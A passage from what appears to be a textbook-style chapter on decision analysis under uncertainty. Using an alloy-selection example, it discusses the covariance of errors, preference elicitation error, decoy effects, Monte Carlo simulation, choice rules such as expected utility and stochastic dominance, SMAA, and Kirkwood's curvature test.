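Omitting the covariance makes little difference for P and Q. More weight on strength raises P's value and slightly lowers Q's, so the covariance is negative and omitting it makes the standard deviation of the difference between their values a little too small. P and R have nearly parallel profiles, so their values rise and fall together. For this pair the short formula gives 0.05/0.035, or about 1.4, which is too low for Jessop's test to distinguish them, even though P is better under every possible set of weights.

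Jessop used the test to sort twenty American MBA programmes into four clusters, but some of the pairs he grouped together may be easy to separate. Jessop (2014), in *IMP*, corrected the method by using the full covariance matrix to calculate the variance of the difference.

Jessop reports that some analysts think it foolish to put a probability distribution on a value judgement, because a person who is unsure of their values should explore the consequences of different weights until the doubt is resolved. That seems right when there is time and the doubt does go away. But some imprecision may remain, and then the engineer needs to know whether it could reverse the ranking.

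### How much people's answers vary

Two weeks later, Jessop's graduate weighted the attributes again, this time by judging for every pair how many times more important one attribute was than the other. Her weight for how far graduates had achieved their aims rose from 0.21 to 0.32. That increase is about five times the standard deviation of 0.021 that the Dirichlet model had given the weight. The overall precision $\nu$ fell from 357 to 42, which makes the standard deviation of a given weight nearly three times as large.

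The ratios also contradicted each other. The ranges she put around them implied a standard deviation of 0.029 for the same weight, while the contradictions implied 0.137. Three MBA students each stated ranges, and for eight of the nine attributes they disagreed with each other by more than their average stated imprecision. With so few people this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a person's stated range can greatly understate how far their answers would move.

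Laskey and Fischer found much more stable judgements in *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987). Their participants assigned utilities to the outcomes of air pollution policies, which differed in cost to consumers, illness and deaths. The answers changed little over two weeks, and an additive function fitted to one session predicted the answers in the other very accurately. Jessop's graduate also gave her judgements two weeks apart, but she used a different method the second time, which may well explain more of her shift than the passage of time. Stability is also limited evidence of accuracy, because repeating a biased question does not reveal the bias.

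Laskey and Fischer also found that when participants ranked the outcomes before assigning utilities, the errors in successive answers were highly correlated. A participant who rated one outcome too high would tend to rate the next too high as well. Like shared measurement errors, these errors partly cancel when neighbouring outcomes in the ranking are compared. Allowing for the correlation made little difference to how well the fitted functions predicted the other session.

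Choices between gambles are less consistent. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people facing the same risky choice a second time make the same decision about 75–85% of the time.

### One draw or several

In *A Measurement Error Approach for Modeling Consumer Risk Preference*, Eliashberg and Hauser (1985) worked out the consequences of two ways a person's inconsistency can enter a comparison. They treat every answer a consumer gives as if it came from a utility function with a randomly drawn parameter.

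In their example, a household is choosing a heating system that will save between \$200 and \$1,200 a year. The utility of saving $x$ dollars is

$$u(x) = \left(\frac{x - 200}{1000}\right)^r,$$

where a lower $r$ means more aversion to risk. The household considers \$600 for certain as good as a 65% chance of \$1,200 with \$200 otherwise. This implies $0.4^r = 0.65$, so $r$ is 0.47. Eight more questions of the same type give values between 0.46 and 0.56. Eliashberg and Hauser made up these answers for illustration, and estimate a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.03.

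They then predict a new choice between oil and gas heating. Oil offers a 30% chance of saving \$1,200 and gas a 50% chance of saving \$600, with \$200 as the other outcome in both cases. The household prefers oil only if $r$ exceeds about 0.56, which has a probability of 0.027.

This calculation uses one draw of $r$ for the whole comparison. A household might instead draw a new $r$ for each system it evaluates, which would in general give different choice probabilities. The same distinction applies to the weights for the alloys. If an engineer draws one set of weights and applies it to both alloys, the full variance formula applies, including the covariance. If the engineer's weights change between looking at P and looking at R, the errors are independent and the variances add. Jessop's 2011 formula is therefore correct for a person who judges each alternative as a whole with slightly different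 weights each time, but wrong for an analyst who applies the same weights to every alternative in a spreadsheet.

People would never choose R over P with one draw but would do so about 8% of the time with separate draws, so observing their choices could help to tell the two apart. Many current models, including Chen and Liu's, instead add a separate random error to each alternative's utility. The chance of a mistake then depends only on the gap between the two utilities. A lead of 0.05 gives the same chance whether one alloy is better on both attributes, as P is compared with R, or each alloy is better on one.

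### Conflicting attributes

Judgement errors also depend on the alternative being judged. Fischer, Luce and Jia's *Attribute conflict and preference uncertainty* reports an experiment in which people took longer and made larger errors when an alternative was good on some attributes and bad on others. They were faster and more accurate when an alternative's attributes were very high or very low. The alternatives that took longest to judge also tended to have the largest errors, so an analyst could treat hesitation as a rough sign of error.

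*Attribute conflict and preference uncertainty*, a companion paper by the same researchers, explains both effects with random weights and curvature. The alloys show why this should work. If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation of an alloy's overall value is 0.05 times the gap between its two scores, which gives 0.025 for P, whose scores conflict, and only 0.002 for Q.

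Random curvature accounts for the effect of extreme levels. If a single-attribute function is $x^c$, where $c$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, every curve equals 0 at level 0 and 1 at level 1, so the curves differ only in between. The resulting error in the score is about 0.035 at a level of 0.5 but 0.005 at 0.95. In the researchers' simulations, the version with a multiplicative value function reproduced both effects.

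A person's judgments are therefore less convenient to work with than the strength test, which has the same error for every alloy. Overall judgments of the alloys will be less reliable for P than for Q.

### Comparing attribute by attribute

All these models assume that a person forms a separate value for each alternative, however noisy, and then compares the values. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, tested that assumption in a task with an objectively correct answer. They showed 112 participants two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, for 0.5 or 0.9 seconds per pair. Participants then had to pick the sequence with the higher average, and they earned more money for better choices. In half of the trials, they named the sequence to discard instead of the one to keep.

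For the difficult trials, Mezzadri and Woodford divided the range from 12 to 88 into seven bands and drew one number from each band for each sequence. They presented the same two sets of numbers in different pairings. In one condition, both numbers in a pair came from the same band. In the others, they came from bands one or two steps apart, with the last bands wrapping round to the first. A smaller example with three pairs shows how the pairings differ.

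| Pairing | Left and right numbers | Right minus left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 20 and 22, 50 and 47, 80 and 84 | +2, −3, +4 | +3 |
| Shifted | 20 and 47, 50 and 84, 80 and 22 | +27, +34, −58 | +3 |

The right-hand sequence is larger by 3 in both close and shifted pairs. Yet participants were correct in 74% of trials with close pairs and in only 52–53% with shifted pairs, hardly better than guessing. These figures exclude six people who did poorly on the easy trials. The pattern held at both speeds and in both tasks. Longer viewing made no significant difference to accuracy overall, and participants were slightly more accurate when choosing what to keep (64%) than in the other task (62%).

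If people valued each sequence independently, the pairing could not matter, because each sequence contains the same numbers in every condition. The result therefore rules out simple addition with random noise, as well as models in which people distort each number before adding, or give extra weight to large numbers or to a number's rank within its own sequence. Mezzadri and Woodford's benchmark model of independent valuation also allowed people to give more weight to recent numbers, but it still failed to reproduce the gap in accuracy.

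They considered two ways in which comparing pair by pair could cause the errors. One is that people distort the differences before adding them, so that a difference $d$ counts as

$$\mathrm{sign}(d)\,|d|^\beta.$$

With $\beta = 1$ there is no distortion. With $\beta = 2$, large differences dominate. The close pairs in the example then add up to +11, which gives the right answer, but the shifted pairs add up to −1,479, which gives the wrong one. With $\beta = 0$, a person counts which side wins more pairs.

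Alternatively, people may add the differences correctly on average but perceive large ones less precisely. If the standard deviation of the noise in each difference is proportional to its size, the total is about 13 times noisier with the shifted pairs than with the close ones, while the true lead is still 3. In a related model by Shubatt and Yang, precision depends on the net difference divided by the sum of the absolute differences, which is 3/9 for the close pairs and 3/119 for the shifted ones.

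The model with distortion alone fitted about 55–60% of participants best, and one of the two noise models fitted about 30–40% best. But the distortion model underestimated accuracy with close pairs, and the noise models predicted overall accuracy better. Mezzadri and Woodford then combined distortion with noise, and the combined models fitted most participants best. Participants differed mainly in the distortion. Sorting them by their raw answers gave two groups, one that tended to give large differences somewhat too much weight and one that gave them too little. Some members of the second group came close to just counting wins.

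P and Q are very hard to compare, as measured by Shubatt and Yang's ratio. The strength difference of 0.28 and the elongation difference of 0.26 nearly cancel, so the ratio is 0.02/0.54, or 0.04. The ratio for P and R is 1, the highest possible, because both differences favour P. Someone comparing alloys by eye can therefore be expected to choose R over P rarely, but to choose the worse of P and Q often.

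The experimenters flashed numbers in pairs they had chosen, whereas an engineer can look at a table for as long as necessary, and strength and elongation come in natural pairs. Mezzadri and Woodford note that they tested only numbers and only two options at a time. The result still supports using a formula to add the values, since a formula gives the same answer however the numbers are arranged.

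### When a third option changes the choice

If people compare alternatives attribute by attribute, adding an alternative can change how they see the others. In the *attraction effect*, people become more likely to choose an option when a slightly worse version of it, called a decoy, is also on offer. R could be a decoy for P because it is worse than P on both attributes but better than Q on at least one.

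In an experiment by Douglas Wedell, people chose between an 83% chance of \$12 and a 67% chance of \$15, which are worth almost the same on average. A third gamble, the decoy, was slightly worse than one of these two. In about 20% of the matched pairs of choices, people switched between the two gambles, each time picking the one that the decoy was slightly worse than. Many researchers have taken such reversals as proof that people are not maximizing value, because an option that nobody wants should not affect the choice between the other two.

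Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue the opposite. Suppose a person cannot tell which of P and Q is better but can see that P is better than R. If the three values are random draws from the same distribution, the observation leaves three equally likely orders:

- P, Q, R
- P, R, Q
- Q, P, R

P is ahead of Q in two of the three orderings that place P above R, so the probability that P is better than Q has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Ignoring the comparison with R would discard evidence that P is good.

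Their full model gives the chooser a noisy calculation of each option's value and a separate, fairly accurate observation of which option is higher on each attribute. The chooser then picks the option with the highest expected value given both. In simulations, this chooser earned more than one who used only the noisy calculation. The model reproduced Wedell's reversals, and their absence when the decoy was no closer to one option than to the other. The reversals vanished when the calculation had no noise. The model also predicts the *compromise effect*, in which an option gains when a new one makes it the middle choice.

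The argument depends on how R came to be among the options. If a salesman creates R by taking P and making it slightly worse, P was certain to beat R, so the probability that P beats Q stays at 1/2. Experimenters construct decoys in much the same way. Howes and colleagues can answer that people bring habits from ordinary choices, where options vary more or less at random. That would explain why the habit exists, but the habit would still mislead anyone facing a deliberate decoy.

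The model also does not fully explain how people respond to an unavailable option that is better than one of the available ones. It predicts that they become less likely to choose the option it beats. One experiment with gambles found this, but experiments with consumer products often found the reverse, and in another study the direction depended on whether people knew beforehand that the option was unavailable. The model does not distinguish these situations. It also predicts that the attraction effect disappears when the correlation between the attributes is below about −0.9. It does not describe the mental process, so several psychological theories of comparison are compatible with it.

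Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of expected value on attraction effect preference reversals*, point out that the options in the classic experiments on the attraction effect were nearly equal in value, so people lost almost nothing by reversing their preference. They therefore varied the difference in value. Howes and colleagues cite earlier work by Farmer in which a larger difference weakened the effect.

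An engineer who calculates overall values from separate readings doesn't need R to compare P and Q. If the errors are independent and the engineer already knows how alloys of this kind vary, R's readings contain no information about whether P is better than Q.

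## Rules for choosing between uncertain values

An engineer who knows how errors spread out the overall values still needs a rule for choosing which alloy to order. For a weighted sum, a formula gives the probability that P is better than Q, but the engineer may not want to choose by that probability. The formula also covers only two alternatives and fails at kinks and thresholds. Simulation works in all these cases, and the engineer can apply any rule to its results.

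### Simulating the overall values

In their 2012 study, Leber and Herrmann proposed the *Monte Carlo method* for carrying errors in the attributes through to the final decision. It has four steps:

1. For every attribute of every alternative, draw a random error from the error distribution and subtract it from the reading. The result is one magnitude that could have produced that reading.
2. Put these magnitudes into the value function.
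3. Record the overall values and the ranking.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

For the two alloys and a weighted sum, three draws might look like this:

| Draw | P: strength, elongation | P's value | Q: strength, elongation | Q's value | Better alloy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83, 0.43 | 0.630 | 0.70, 0.64 | 0.670 | Q |
| 2 | 0.97, 0.38 | 0.675 | 0.55, 0.69 | 0.620 | P |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.46 | 0.670 | 0.66, 0.60 | 0.630 | P |

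Over many draws the values average 0.65 and 0.64, and P has the higher value about 55% of the time, as the formula predicts. To include a calibration offset, the analyst draws one offset per round and applies it to both alloys.

Measurement scientists also use Monte Carlo simulation. *The use of a Monte Carlo method for uncertainty calculation* (Cox, Harris and colleagues, 2006) applies it to readings of neutron radiation. *Monte Carlo Simulation*, a page from a software manual, presents it as a cross-check on a result and its uncertainty.

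The number of draws affects only the precision of the simulation. With 100 draws, the estimated probability that P is better has a standard error of 0.05, and about 13% of such simulations would wrongly show Q to be better more often than P. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.005. The engineer would need more readings to be surer about the alloys themselves.

Centring the draws on the readings also assumes that the engineer knew nothing about the magnitudes before the tests. Herrmann and Mehta's update rule multiplies the prior probability of each magnitude by the probability of the error that would explain the reading, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If all magnitudes were equally likely beforehand, only the error probabilities affect the result, and symmetric errors give a belief centred on the reading.

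Even then, the average belief can differ from the reading near a hard limit. In Herrmann and Mehta's simulations, no magnitude can exceed 15, so a reading of 14 cannot come from a magnitude of 16 or 17. With their most precise error distribution, the belief after that reading averages 13.7. The alloy engineer's prior is not flat either, so using it would move the centre of the draws.

### Four rules

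The most common rule is to choose the alternative with the highest average value over the draws, or the highest average utility if the engineer is not neutral towards risk. This rule minimizes the expected *opportunity cost*, which is the utility of the truly best alternative minus that of the one chosen. If $\xi_i$ is the true utility of alternative $i$, then

$$E\big[\max_h \xi_h - \xi_i\big] = E\big[\max_h \xi_h\big] - E[\xi_i].$$

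The first term on the right is the same whichever alternative the engineer chooses, so the expected opportunity cost is lowest for the alternative with the highest $E[\xi_i]$. It is 0.027 for P and 0.037 for Q. An engineer who picks P has a 45% chance of picking the worse alloy, but loses little on average.

Another rule is to choose the alternative that ranks first in the most draws, and so has the highest probability of being best. This rule minimizes the expected *0–1 loss*, which is 0 for a best choice and 1 for any other, whatever the size of the shortfall.

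*Stochastic dominance* compares whole distributions. One alternative *first-order dominates* another if, for every level of value, its chance of exceeding that level is at least as high as the other's, and for some levels higher. Anyone who prefers more value to less should choose it, whatever their attitude to risk. With draws centred on the readings, P first-order dominates Q under the weighted sum, because their distributions have the same shape and P's is shifted up by 0.01. An alternative can therefore first-order dominate another even when it has only a 55% chance of being better.

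*Second-order dominance* is a weaker relation that applies to everyone who is neutral or averse to risk. For normal distributions, it requires a mean at least as high and a standard deviation no larger, with at least one strictly better. An alloy at 0.65 with an error of 0.05 therefore second-order dominates one at 0.64 with an error of 0.10. It doesn't dominate the noisier alloy in the first-order sense, because the noisier alloy has a better chance of exceeding 0.80.

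The last rule, *majority judgment*, comes from voting theory. Balinski and Laraki (2010) proposed it in *Majority judgment* for elections and competitions. Judges grade every candidate, and each candidate's result is the median of its grades. Leber and Herrmann suggested it as one way to choose between uncertain overall values. Each draw can serve as a judge, with each alloy's simulated value as its grade, and the alloy with the highest median wins.

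### When the rules disagree

P wins under all four rules, but the rules can lead to different choices between other alloys. Suppose the engineer knows that alloy S has an overall value of exactly 0.60. The value of alloy T depends on which of two heat treatments it received, and the supplier has lost the record. There is a 40% chance that T's value is 0.90 and a 60% chance that it is 0.50.

| Measure | S | T | Choice |
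|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.60 | 0.66 | T |
| Expected opportunity cost | 0.12 | 0.06 | T |
| Probability of being best | 0.60 | 0.40 | S |
| Median value | 0.60 | 0.50 | S |

Neither alloy dominates the other, even in the second-order sense, because T has a lower worst value and S has a lower average.

S is more often the better alloy, but when it is worse, it is worse by 0.30, whereas T is never worse by more than 0.10. The size of these differences matters to the engineer because it affects how well the part performs, so expected utility is the right rule. The probability of being best suits tasks where only the best choice has any value, such as naming the strongest alloy in a contest. It also suits research on how often a selection method finds the best alternative. Leber's dissertation, *Optimal Budget-Constrained Sample Allocation for Selection Decisions with Multiple Uncertain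 Attributes*, uses it this way.

The probability rule selects the certain alloy here, but it can also select a risky one. Suppose T were worth 0.62 with probability 0.6 and 0.10 otherwise. T would then be more likely to have the higher value, so the rule would select it, risking a loss of 0.50 for a gain of 0.02.

Real caution requires a concave utility function. Herrmann and Mehta use

$$U(v) = \frac{1 - e^{-\gamma v}}{1 - e^{-\gamma}},$$

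where a higher $\gamma$ means more aversion to risk. In the original case, with $\gamma = 2$, T still wins, with an expected utility of 0.825 against 0.808. With $\gamma = 5$, S wins by 0.957 to 0.953. The choice changes at a $\gamma$ of about 3.7, which is well inside the range of 1 to 10 that Herrmann and Mehta simulated. At $\gamma = 5$, going from 0.60 to 0.90 adds only 0.039 of utility, while falling from 0.60 to 0.50 costs 0.033, and the fall is more likely. The probability of being best stays at 0.60 for S throughout.

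That stability is the best argument for the probability rule and for medians. Both still work when the value function is purely ordinal, but both ignore how much better or worse one alloy is than another. An engineer who can judge the size of those differences, even roughly, would do better to build a utility function.

Another weakness of the probability rule is that, with more than two alternatives, removing one that wasn't chosen can change the choice. Suppose two similar alloys each have an overall value of 0.65 with an error of 0.02, and a third has 0.64 with an error of 0.10. If the errors are normal and independent, the third alloy has about a 42% probability of being best, against 29% for each of the others. The rule therefore chooses the third alloy, even though it has the lowest average and the largest error, because the two similar alloys split the remaining 58%. If either of them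 were removed, the rule would choose the other. Ranking by average or median avoids this problem because each alloy's figure doesn't depend on which other alloys are listed.

If errors are related, the most likely winner can be an alternative that another one dominates. Suppose one alloy scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in three equally likely cases, and another scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 in the same three cases. The second alloy is better in two of the three cases, but the first dominates it, because both can score 0.5 or 0.7 and the first alloy's remaining score is 0.3, while the second's is 0.2.

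How an analyst summarizes the uncertainty can also decide the result. T's value has a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.20. An analyst given only these two numbers might simulate T with a normal distribution and find a 62% chance that T is better than S, when the true chance is 40%. The analyst would then switch to T under the probability rule, but the choice under the expected-value rule would not change. Durbach (2010) set out to show in a thesis that the format used to summarize uncertainty influences the final decision.

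### The rules applied and compared

Leber and Herrmann (2012) illustrated the Monte Carlo method with radiation detection systems for US airports. The simulation gives each system a distribution of overall values, and they showed how an analyst could choose between these distributions using techniques that include stochastic dominance and majority judgment. Expected utility seems the natural starting point for a purchase like this one, because a system that detects almost as much as the best one is almost as useful.

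In their 2013 chapter, Leber and Herrmann used several approaches to choose a roofing firm from customer reviews. In the talk on the same subject, they said that nobody had established techniques for representing this kind of uncertainty or carrying it through a decision analysis. That was an overstatement, since the 1989 study of error propagation had already carried errors in ratings through to overall values.

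The roofing problem combines unreliable reviews with chance events such as storms. An analyst who maximizes expected utility can average over both at once. To estimate each firm's probability of being best, however, the analyst should first average over the weather for each simulated set of true qualities, and then record which firm is best. Counting the winner under each individual storm would mix a firm's quality with its luck.

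Leber and Herrmann (2015), in *Impact of Decision and Allocation Rules on Selection Decisions*, compared rules in computational experiments, including picking the alternative with the best expected value and *multinomial selection*. *Efficient multinomial selection in simulation* (1998) describes multinomial selection for simulations in which each run has one winner and each system has a fixed but unknown probability of winning a run. The aim is to find the system most likely to win, so the method follows the probability rule and ignores how much a system wins by.

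Herrmann and Mehta later compared expected utility with the probability of being best, using made-up decisions with either 12 alternatives and 3 attributes or 9 alternatives and 4 attributes. They used twenty decisions of each size and ran each one ten times. The results below are for a risk-neutral decision-maker who measured every attribute of every alternative five times.

| Alternatives and value function | Correct choices out of 200: expected utility | Correct choices out of 200: most likely best | Average opportunity cost: expected utility | Average opportunity cost: most likely best |
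|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, weighted sum | 142 | 130 | 0.0073 | 0.0087 |
| 12, quadratic mean | 145 | 146 | 0.0072 | 0.0069 |
| 9, weighted sum | 148 | 145 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 |
| 9, quadratic mean | 150 | 151 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |

The rules performed almost equally well in every row but the first of the four, where the rule designed to find the best alternative found it less often. Ties may be part of the reason. With whole-number magnitudes, the weighted sum of three attributes can take only 85 different values, so alternatives can easily tie. Herrmann and Mehta's probability calculation assigns a tie to whichever alternative is listed first, although their count of correct choices counts either as correct. The decision-maker's flat priors also did not match how the simulation generated the magnitudes, and neither rule is guaranteed to be optimal when the priors are wrong. The gap could also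 be partly due to chance, since there were only twenty different decisions per size.

Making the decision-maker risk-averse left the probability rule's counts unchanged, as the theory requires, and changed the expected-utility rule's counts by at most two. Because everything was measured five times, there were probably few lopsided beliefs like the one about T. The choice of rule may therefore matter little when alternatives are well measured and their errors are roughly symmetric.

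### When the weights are uncertain too

So far, each draw has used the same weights. *Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) draws the weights at random along with the magnitudes. It was designed for groups that cannot agree on weights and for people who cannot or will not state them.

SMAA's main output is the *rank acceptability* $b_i^r$, the share of draws in which alternative $i$ takes rank $r$. As an integral it is

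$$b_i^r = \int f(\mu) \int_{W_i^r(\mu)} g(w)\, dw\, d\mu,$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the magnitudes $\mu$, $g$ is that of the weights $w$, and $W_i^r(\mu)$ is the set of weights that put alternative $i$ at rank $r$ when the magnitudes are $\mu$.

An alternative's *central weights* are the average of the weights in the draws where it comes first, so they describe the preferences of a typical person who should choose it. Its *confidence factor* is the probability that it is best for someone with exactly those weights. The analyst estimates this probability by fixing the weights and redrawing only the magnitudes. A low confidence factor means that the measurements are too poor to support the alternative even for people whose preferences suit it.

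For the alloys, suppose first that the readings are exact and that the weight on strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. P scores higher than Q when strength has more than 48% of the weight. R, whose readings are 0.05 lower than P's on both attributes, scores higher than Q when strength has more than 57%.

| Alloy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Q | 48% | 9% | 43% |
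| R | 0% | 43% | 57% |

P and Q come first about equally often, but P is never last, while Q often is. This gives a group that wants a compromise a reason to prefer P.

Now take only P and Q, and add the measurement errors:

| Alloy | First-rank acceptability | Central weight of strength | Confidence factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

Q is now slightly ahead of P in acceptability. P's acceptability depends on people who care mostly about strength, which is measured poorly, so errors often reverse their ranking. People who care mostly about elongation can rely on more precise readings. The central weights are probably more useful to the engineer than the near-tie in acceptability. Someone who gives strength about three quarters of the weight can choose P with 90% confidence, and someone who gives it about a quarter can choose Q with even more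 confidence.

### Health systems, diabetes and an obesity drug

Shen, Sui and Fu (2020), in *Using social choice theory and acceptability analysis to measure the value of health systems*, ranked 16 countries by access to care, satisfaction and efficiency. For each of the six ways to order these measures by importance, they calculated the lowest and highest score each country could get with weights in that order. They then ran SMAA on the six ranges as if each were a separate criterion.

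Singapore, which has the best satisfaction and efficiency scores, came first in 90.36% of the draws. South Africa came last in 53.22% and Brazil in 46.23%. Italy was tenth or eleventh in 88% of the draws, so its position hardly depends on the weights. Germany, which has the best access but poor efficiency, was spread over the first dozen places and held none of them in more than 17% of the draws.

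SMAA can also handle criteria on which experts can only rank the options. De Graaf, Postmus and Buskens (2015) used it in *Using Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Research Priority Setting in Biomedical Translational Research Projects* to help a research consortium decide which stage of type 2 diabetes to target with new diagnostic tests. The options were preventing the disease, detecting it before symptoms appear, and preventing complications in either small or large blood vessels. Published studies supplied numbers for survival, the cost of treatment and later savings. For the other three criteria, such as competition from existing tests, experts only ranked the options. In each draw, the method gave these ranks random scores between 0 and 1 that preserved their order.

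Detecting diabetes before symptoms turned out to be a poor investment. Earlier studies had found that it did little for survival or later costs, and cheap questionnaires already provided much of the benefit of the proposed tests. The ranking of the other three options depended strongly on the weights. The analysis is useful even without a clear winner, because it rules out one option and shows the consortium that the remaining disagreement is about values.

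Drug regulators face the same kind of choice when a treatment has both benefits and harms. Multi-criteria decision analysis is the most common quantitative framework in this field, appearing in 62.7% of the 83 documents in a recent review (Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues, 2026, *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*).

E, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making*, tried eight methods, including SMAA, on the weight-loss drug rimonabant. Europe approved the drug in 2006 and withdrew it in January 2009 because of serious psychological side effects, including suicide. The data came from regulators' reports, published literature and six randomized trials. To set the weights, team members rated the importance of each benefit and risk from 0 to 10. Physicians and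 regulators gave the medical view, and statisticians represented the public.

With the lay weights, an ordinary weighted sum favoured rimonabant over placebo, even after moderate changes in the weights. With the regulatory weights, small changes in them reversed the preference. E and colleagues concluded that SMAA dealt better with uncertainty in the data because it could use ranges or distributions, while the weighted sum used one value per criterion. They also liked that SMAA needs no exact weights.

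E and colleagues present the case as a demonstration, and it is better as that than as evidence about the drug. The weights came from ratings of importance, not of swings, and the SMAA model took the range of each criterion from the 95% confidence intervals of the trial data. A larger trial would narrow a criterion's range. If the weight stayed the same, each unit of that outcome would then count for more, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

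### What equally likely weights assume

Critics of SMAA object that acceptability depends on the distribution of weights that the analyst assumes. For P and Q the effect is large:

| Assumption about the weight of strength | Acceptability of P | Acceptability of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
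| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Normal around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

When analysts know nothing about someone's preferences, they often treat all weights as equally likely, but the results then depend on how they set up the attributes. On the rescaled elongation scale, which runs from 0.25 to 0.75 on the original one, P needs 65% of the weight on strength to beat Q. If the readings are exact and all weights are equally likely, P's acceptability drops from 52% to 35%. The engineer could adjust stated weights to undo the change of scale, but here there are none. Splitting strength into yield strength and tensile strength has a similar effect, because it raises the average share of the weight that goes to strength from a half to two thirds.

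The health systems show the same sensitivity. If all combinations of weights for access, satisfaction and efficiency are equally likely and the countries' scores are exact, Singapore comes first for only about 69% of the weights, and Australia or Germany for the rest. The figure of 90.36% is higher largely because Shen and colleagues averaged over six orders of importance. This pulls the effective weights towards equality and makes extreme preferences, such as caring only about access, very rare.

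The standard reply is that analysts should use whatever people can say about their preferences. De Graaf and colleagues explain that the method can restrict the weights it draws to those that fit the available information, and E and colleagues note that it accepts rankings and ranges. Even a weak statement can help. If an engineer says only that the swing in strength is worth at least as much as the swing in elongation, P's acceptability rises from 0.49 to 0.86.

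This reply works when someone can make such a statement. The distribution within the permitted set is still just as arbitrary, and the figure of 0.86 depends on treating a weight of 0.95 as being as plausible as one of 0.55. For an engineer who has gone through swing weighting and would put the weight close to 0.5, the last row of the table applies, and P's advantage nearly disappears. For someone with no stated preferences, a first-rank acceptability of 0.51 means that Q ranks first under 51% of an assumed population of preferences, not that Q has a 51% probability of being the better alloy for them. Choosing Q on that basis means following the majority of those assumed preferences.

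## When average attribute magnitudes are enough

To choose by expected utility, the engineer needs a utility function, which takes questions about gambles, and a probability distribution for every attribute of every alloy. *Operationalizing approximate multiattribute utility functions for use in practice* (1994) describes such an analysis as time-consuming and conceptually difficult for the person making the decision. A simpler model uses one number per attribute, the *expected magnitude*, which is the mean of the engineer's belief about the true level. If $m_{ij}$ is the expected magnitude of attribute $j$ for alternative $i$, the two calculations are

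$$\text{simple: } \sum_j w_j\,u_j(m_{ij}), \qquad \text{full: } \sum_j w_j\,E[u_j(\mu_{ij})].$$

If every $u_j$ is a straight line, the two sums are equal. Analysts who enter a single best estimate for each attribute, a practice Leber and Herrmann criticize, therefore choose the same alternative as someone who simulates the whole distribution, provided their estimates are averages. But they don't learn how doubtful the choice is. If the functions are curved, the two calculations can give different results.

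### Kirkwood's test

In 1992 the decision analyst Craig Kirkwood proposed a test of whether the full calculation is worth doing. His paper, *Estimating the Impact of Uncertainty on a Deterministic Multiattribute Evaluation*, assumes that the analyst has already ranked the alternatives with a weighted sum, and that an additive or multiplicative utility function would suit the decision-maker. The test estimates whether uncertainty about the attribute levels could change that ranking.

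It relies on the second-order curvature term, half the second derivative times the variance. For an additive utility function,

$$E[u] \approx \sum_j w_j\,u_j(m_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j\,u_j''(m_j)\,s_j^2,$$

where $s_j^2$ is now the variance of the belief about attribute $j$. The first sum is the simple model and the second is the correction for uncertainty. The ranking of two alternatives changes only if their corrections differ by more than the lead. Large corrections are harmless as long as they are about the same size for both.

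For P and Q they are exactly the same size. Suppose the engineer's beliefs are centred on the readings, and the engineer has the exponential utility function $U(v)$ with risk aversion $\gamma$, which is multiplicative when $v$ is a weighted sum. If the belief about an alloy's overall value is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the alloy is worth as much to the engineer as a certain value of

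$$m - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma s^2.$$

The engineer used the same tests on both alloys, so $s^2$ is 0.003125 for each. The penalty for risk is therefore the same for both, and P stays 0.01 ahead however much the engineer dislikes risk.

Now suppose a cheaper machine tested P's strength, with an error of 0.20 instead of 0.10. With $\gamma = 5$, the test gives:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overall value | 0.650 | 0.640 |
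| Variance of overall value | 0.0106 | 0.0031 |
| Utility of the mean | 0.9677 | 0.9657 |
| Correction, $\tfrac{1}{2}U''(m)s^2$ | −0.0052 | −0.0016 |
| Approximate expected utility | 0.9626 | 0.9641 |
| Exact expected utility | 0.9622 | 0.9641 |

Both the correction and the exact calculation put Q ahead of P. An engineer who ignored the uncertainty and ordered P would lose the equivalent of only about 0.009 in certain overall value.

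The engineer doesn't need to know $\gamma$ precisely to use this result. The two alloys tie when

$$\gamma = \frac{2(0.650 - 0.640)}{0.010625 - 0.003125} \approx 2.7,$$

so it's enough to know which side of 2.7 the engineer is on. One question settles that. A person with a $\gamma$ of 2.7 would swap an even chance of 0.4 or 0.9 for a certain overall value of 0.57. If the engineer would accept less than 0.57, Q is the better choice, and if the engineer would insist on more, P is.

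Durbach (2010), in *Simplified models for multi-criteria decision analysis under uncertainty*, gives the conditions under which Kirkwood's approximation is close. The uncertain levels should be normally distributed, or there should be enough attributes for their sum to be roughly normal, and the single-attribute utility functions should be close to linear. A modest violation may cause little error. The value of alloy T is either 0.90 or 0.50, depending on a lost heat-treatment record, so its distribution is far from normal. But the approximation predicts that the engineer will switch from T to the safe alloy S at a $\gamma$ of about 3.5, and the correct figure is 3.7.

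In *Approximating Risk Aversion in Decision Analysis Applications*, Kirkwood (2004) later used simulations of single-attribute decisions to derive guidelines for when an analyst should calculate expected utility and when expected value is enough.

### Attributes that vary together

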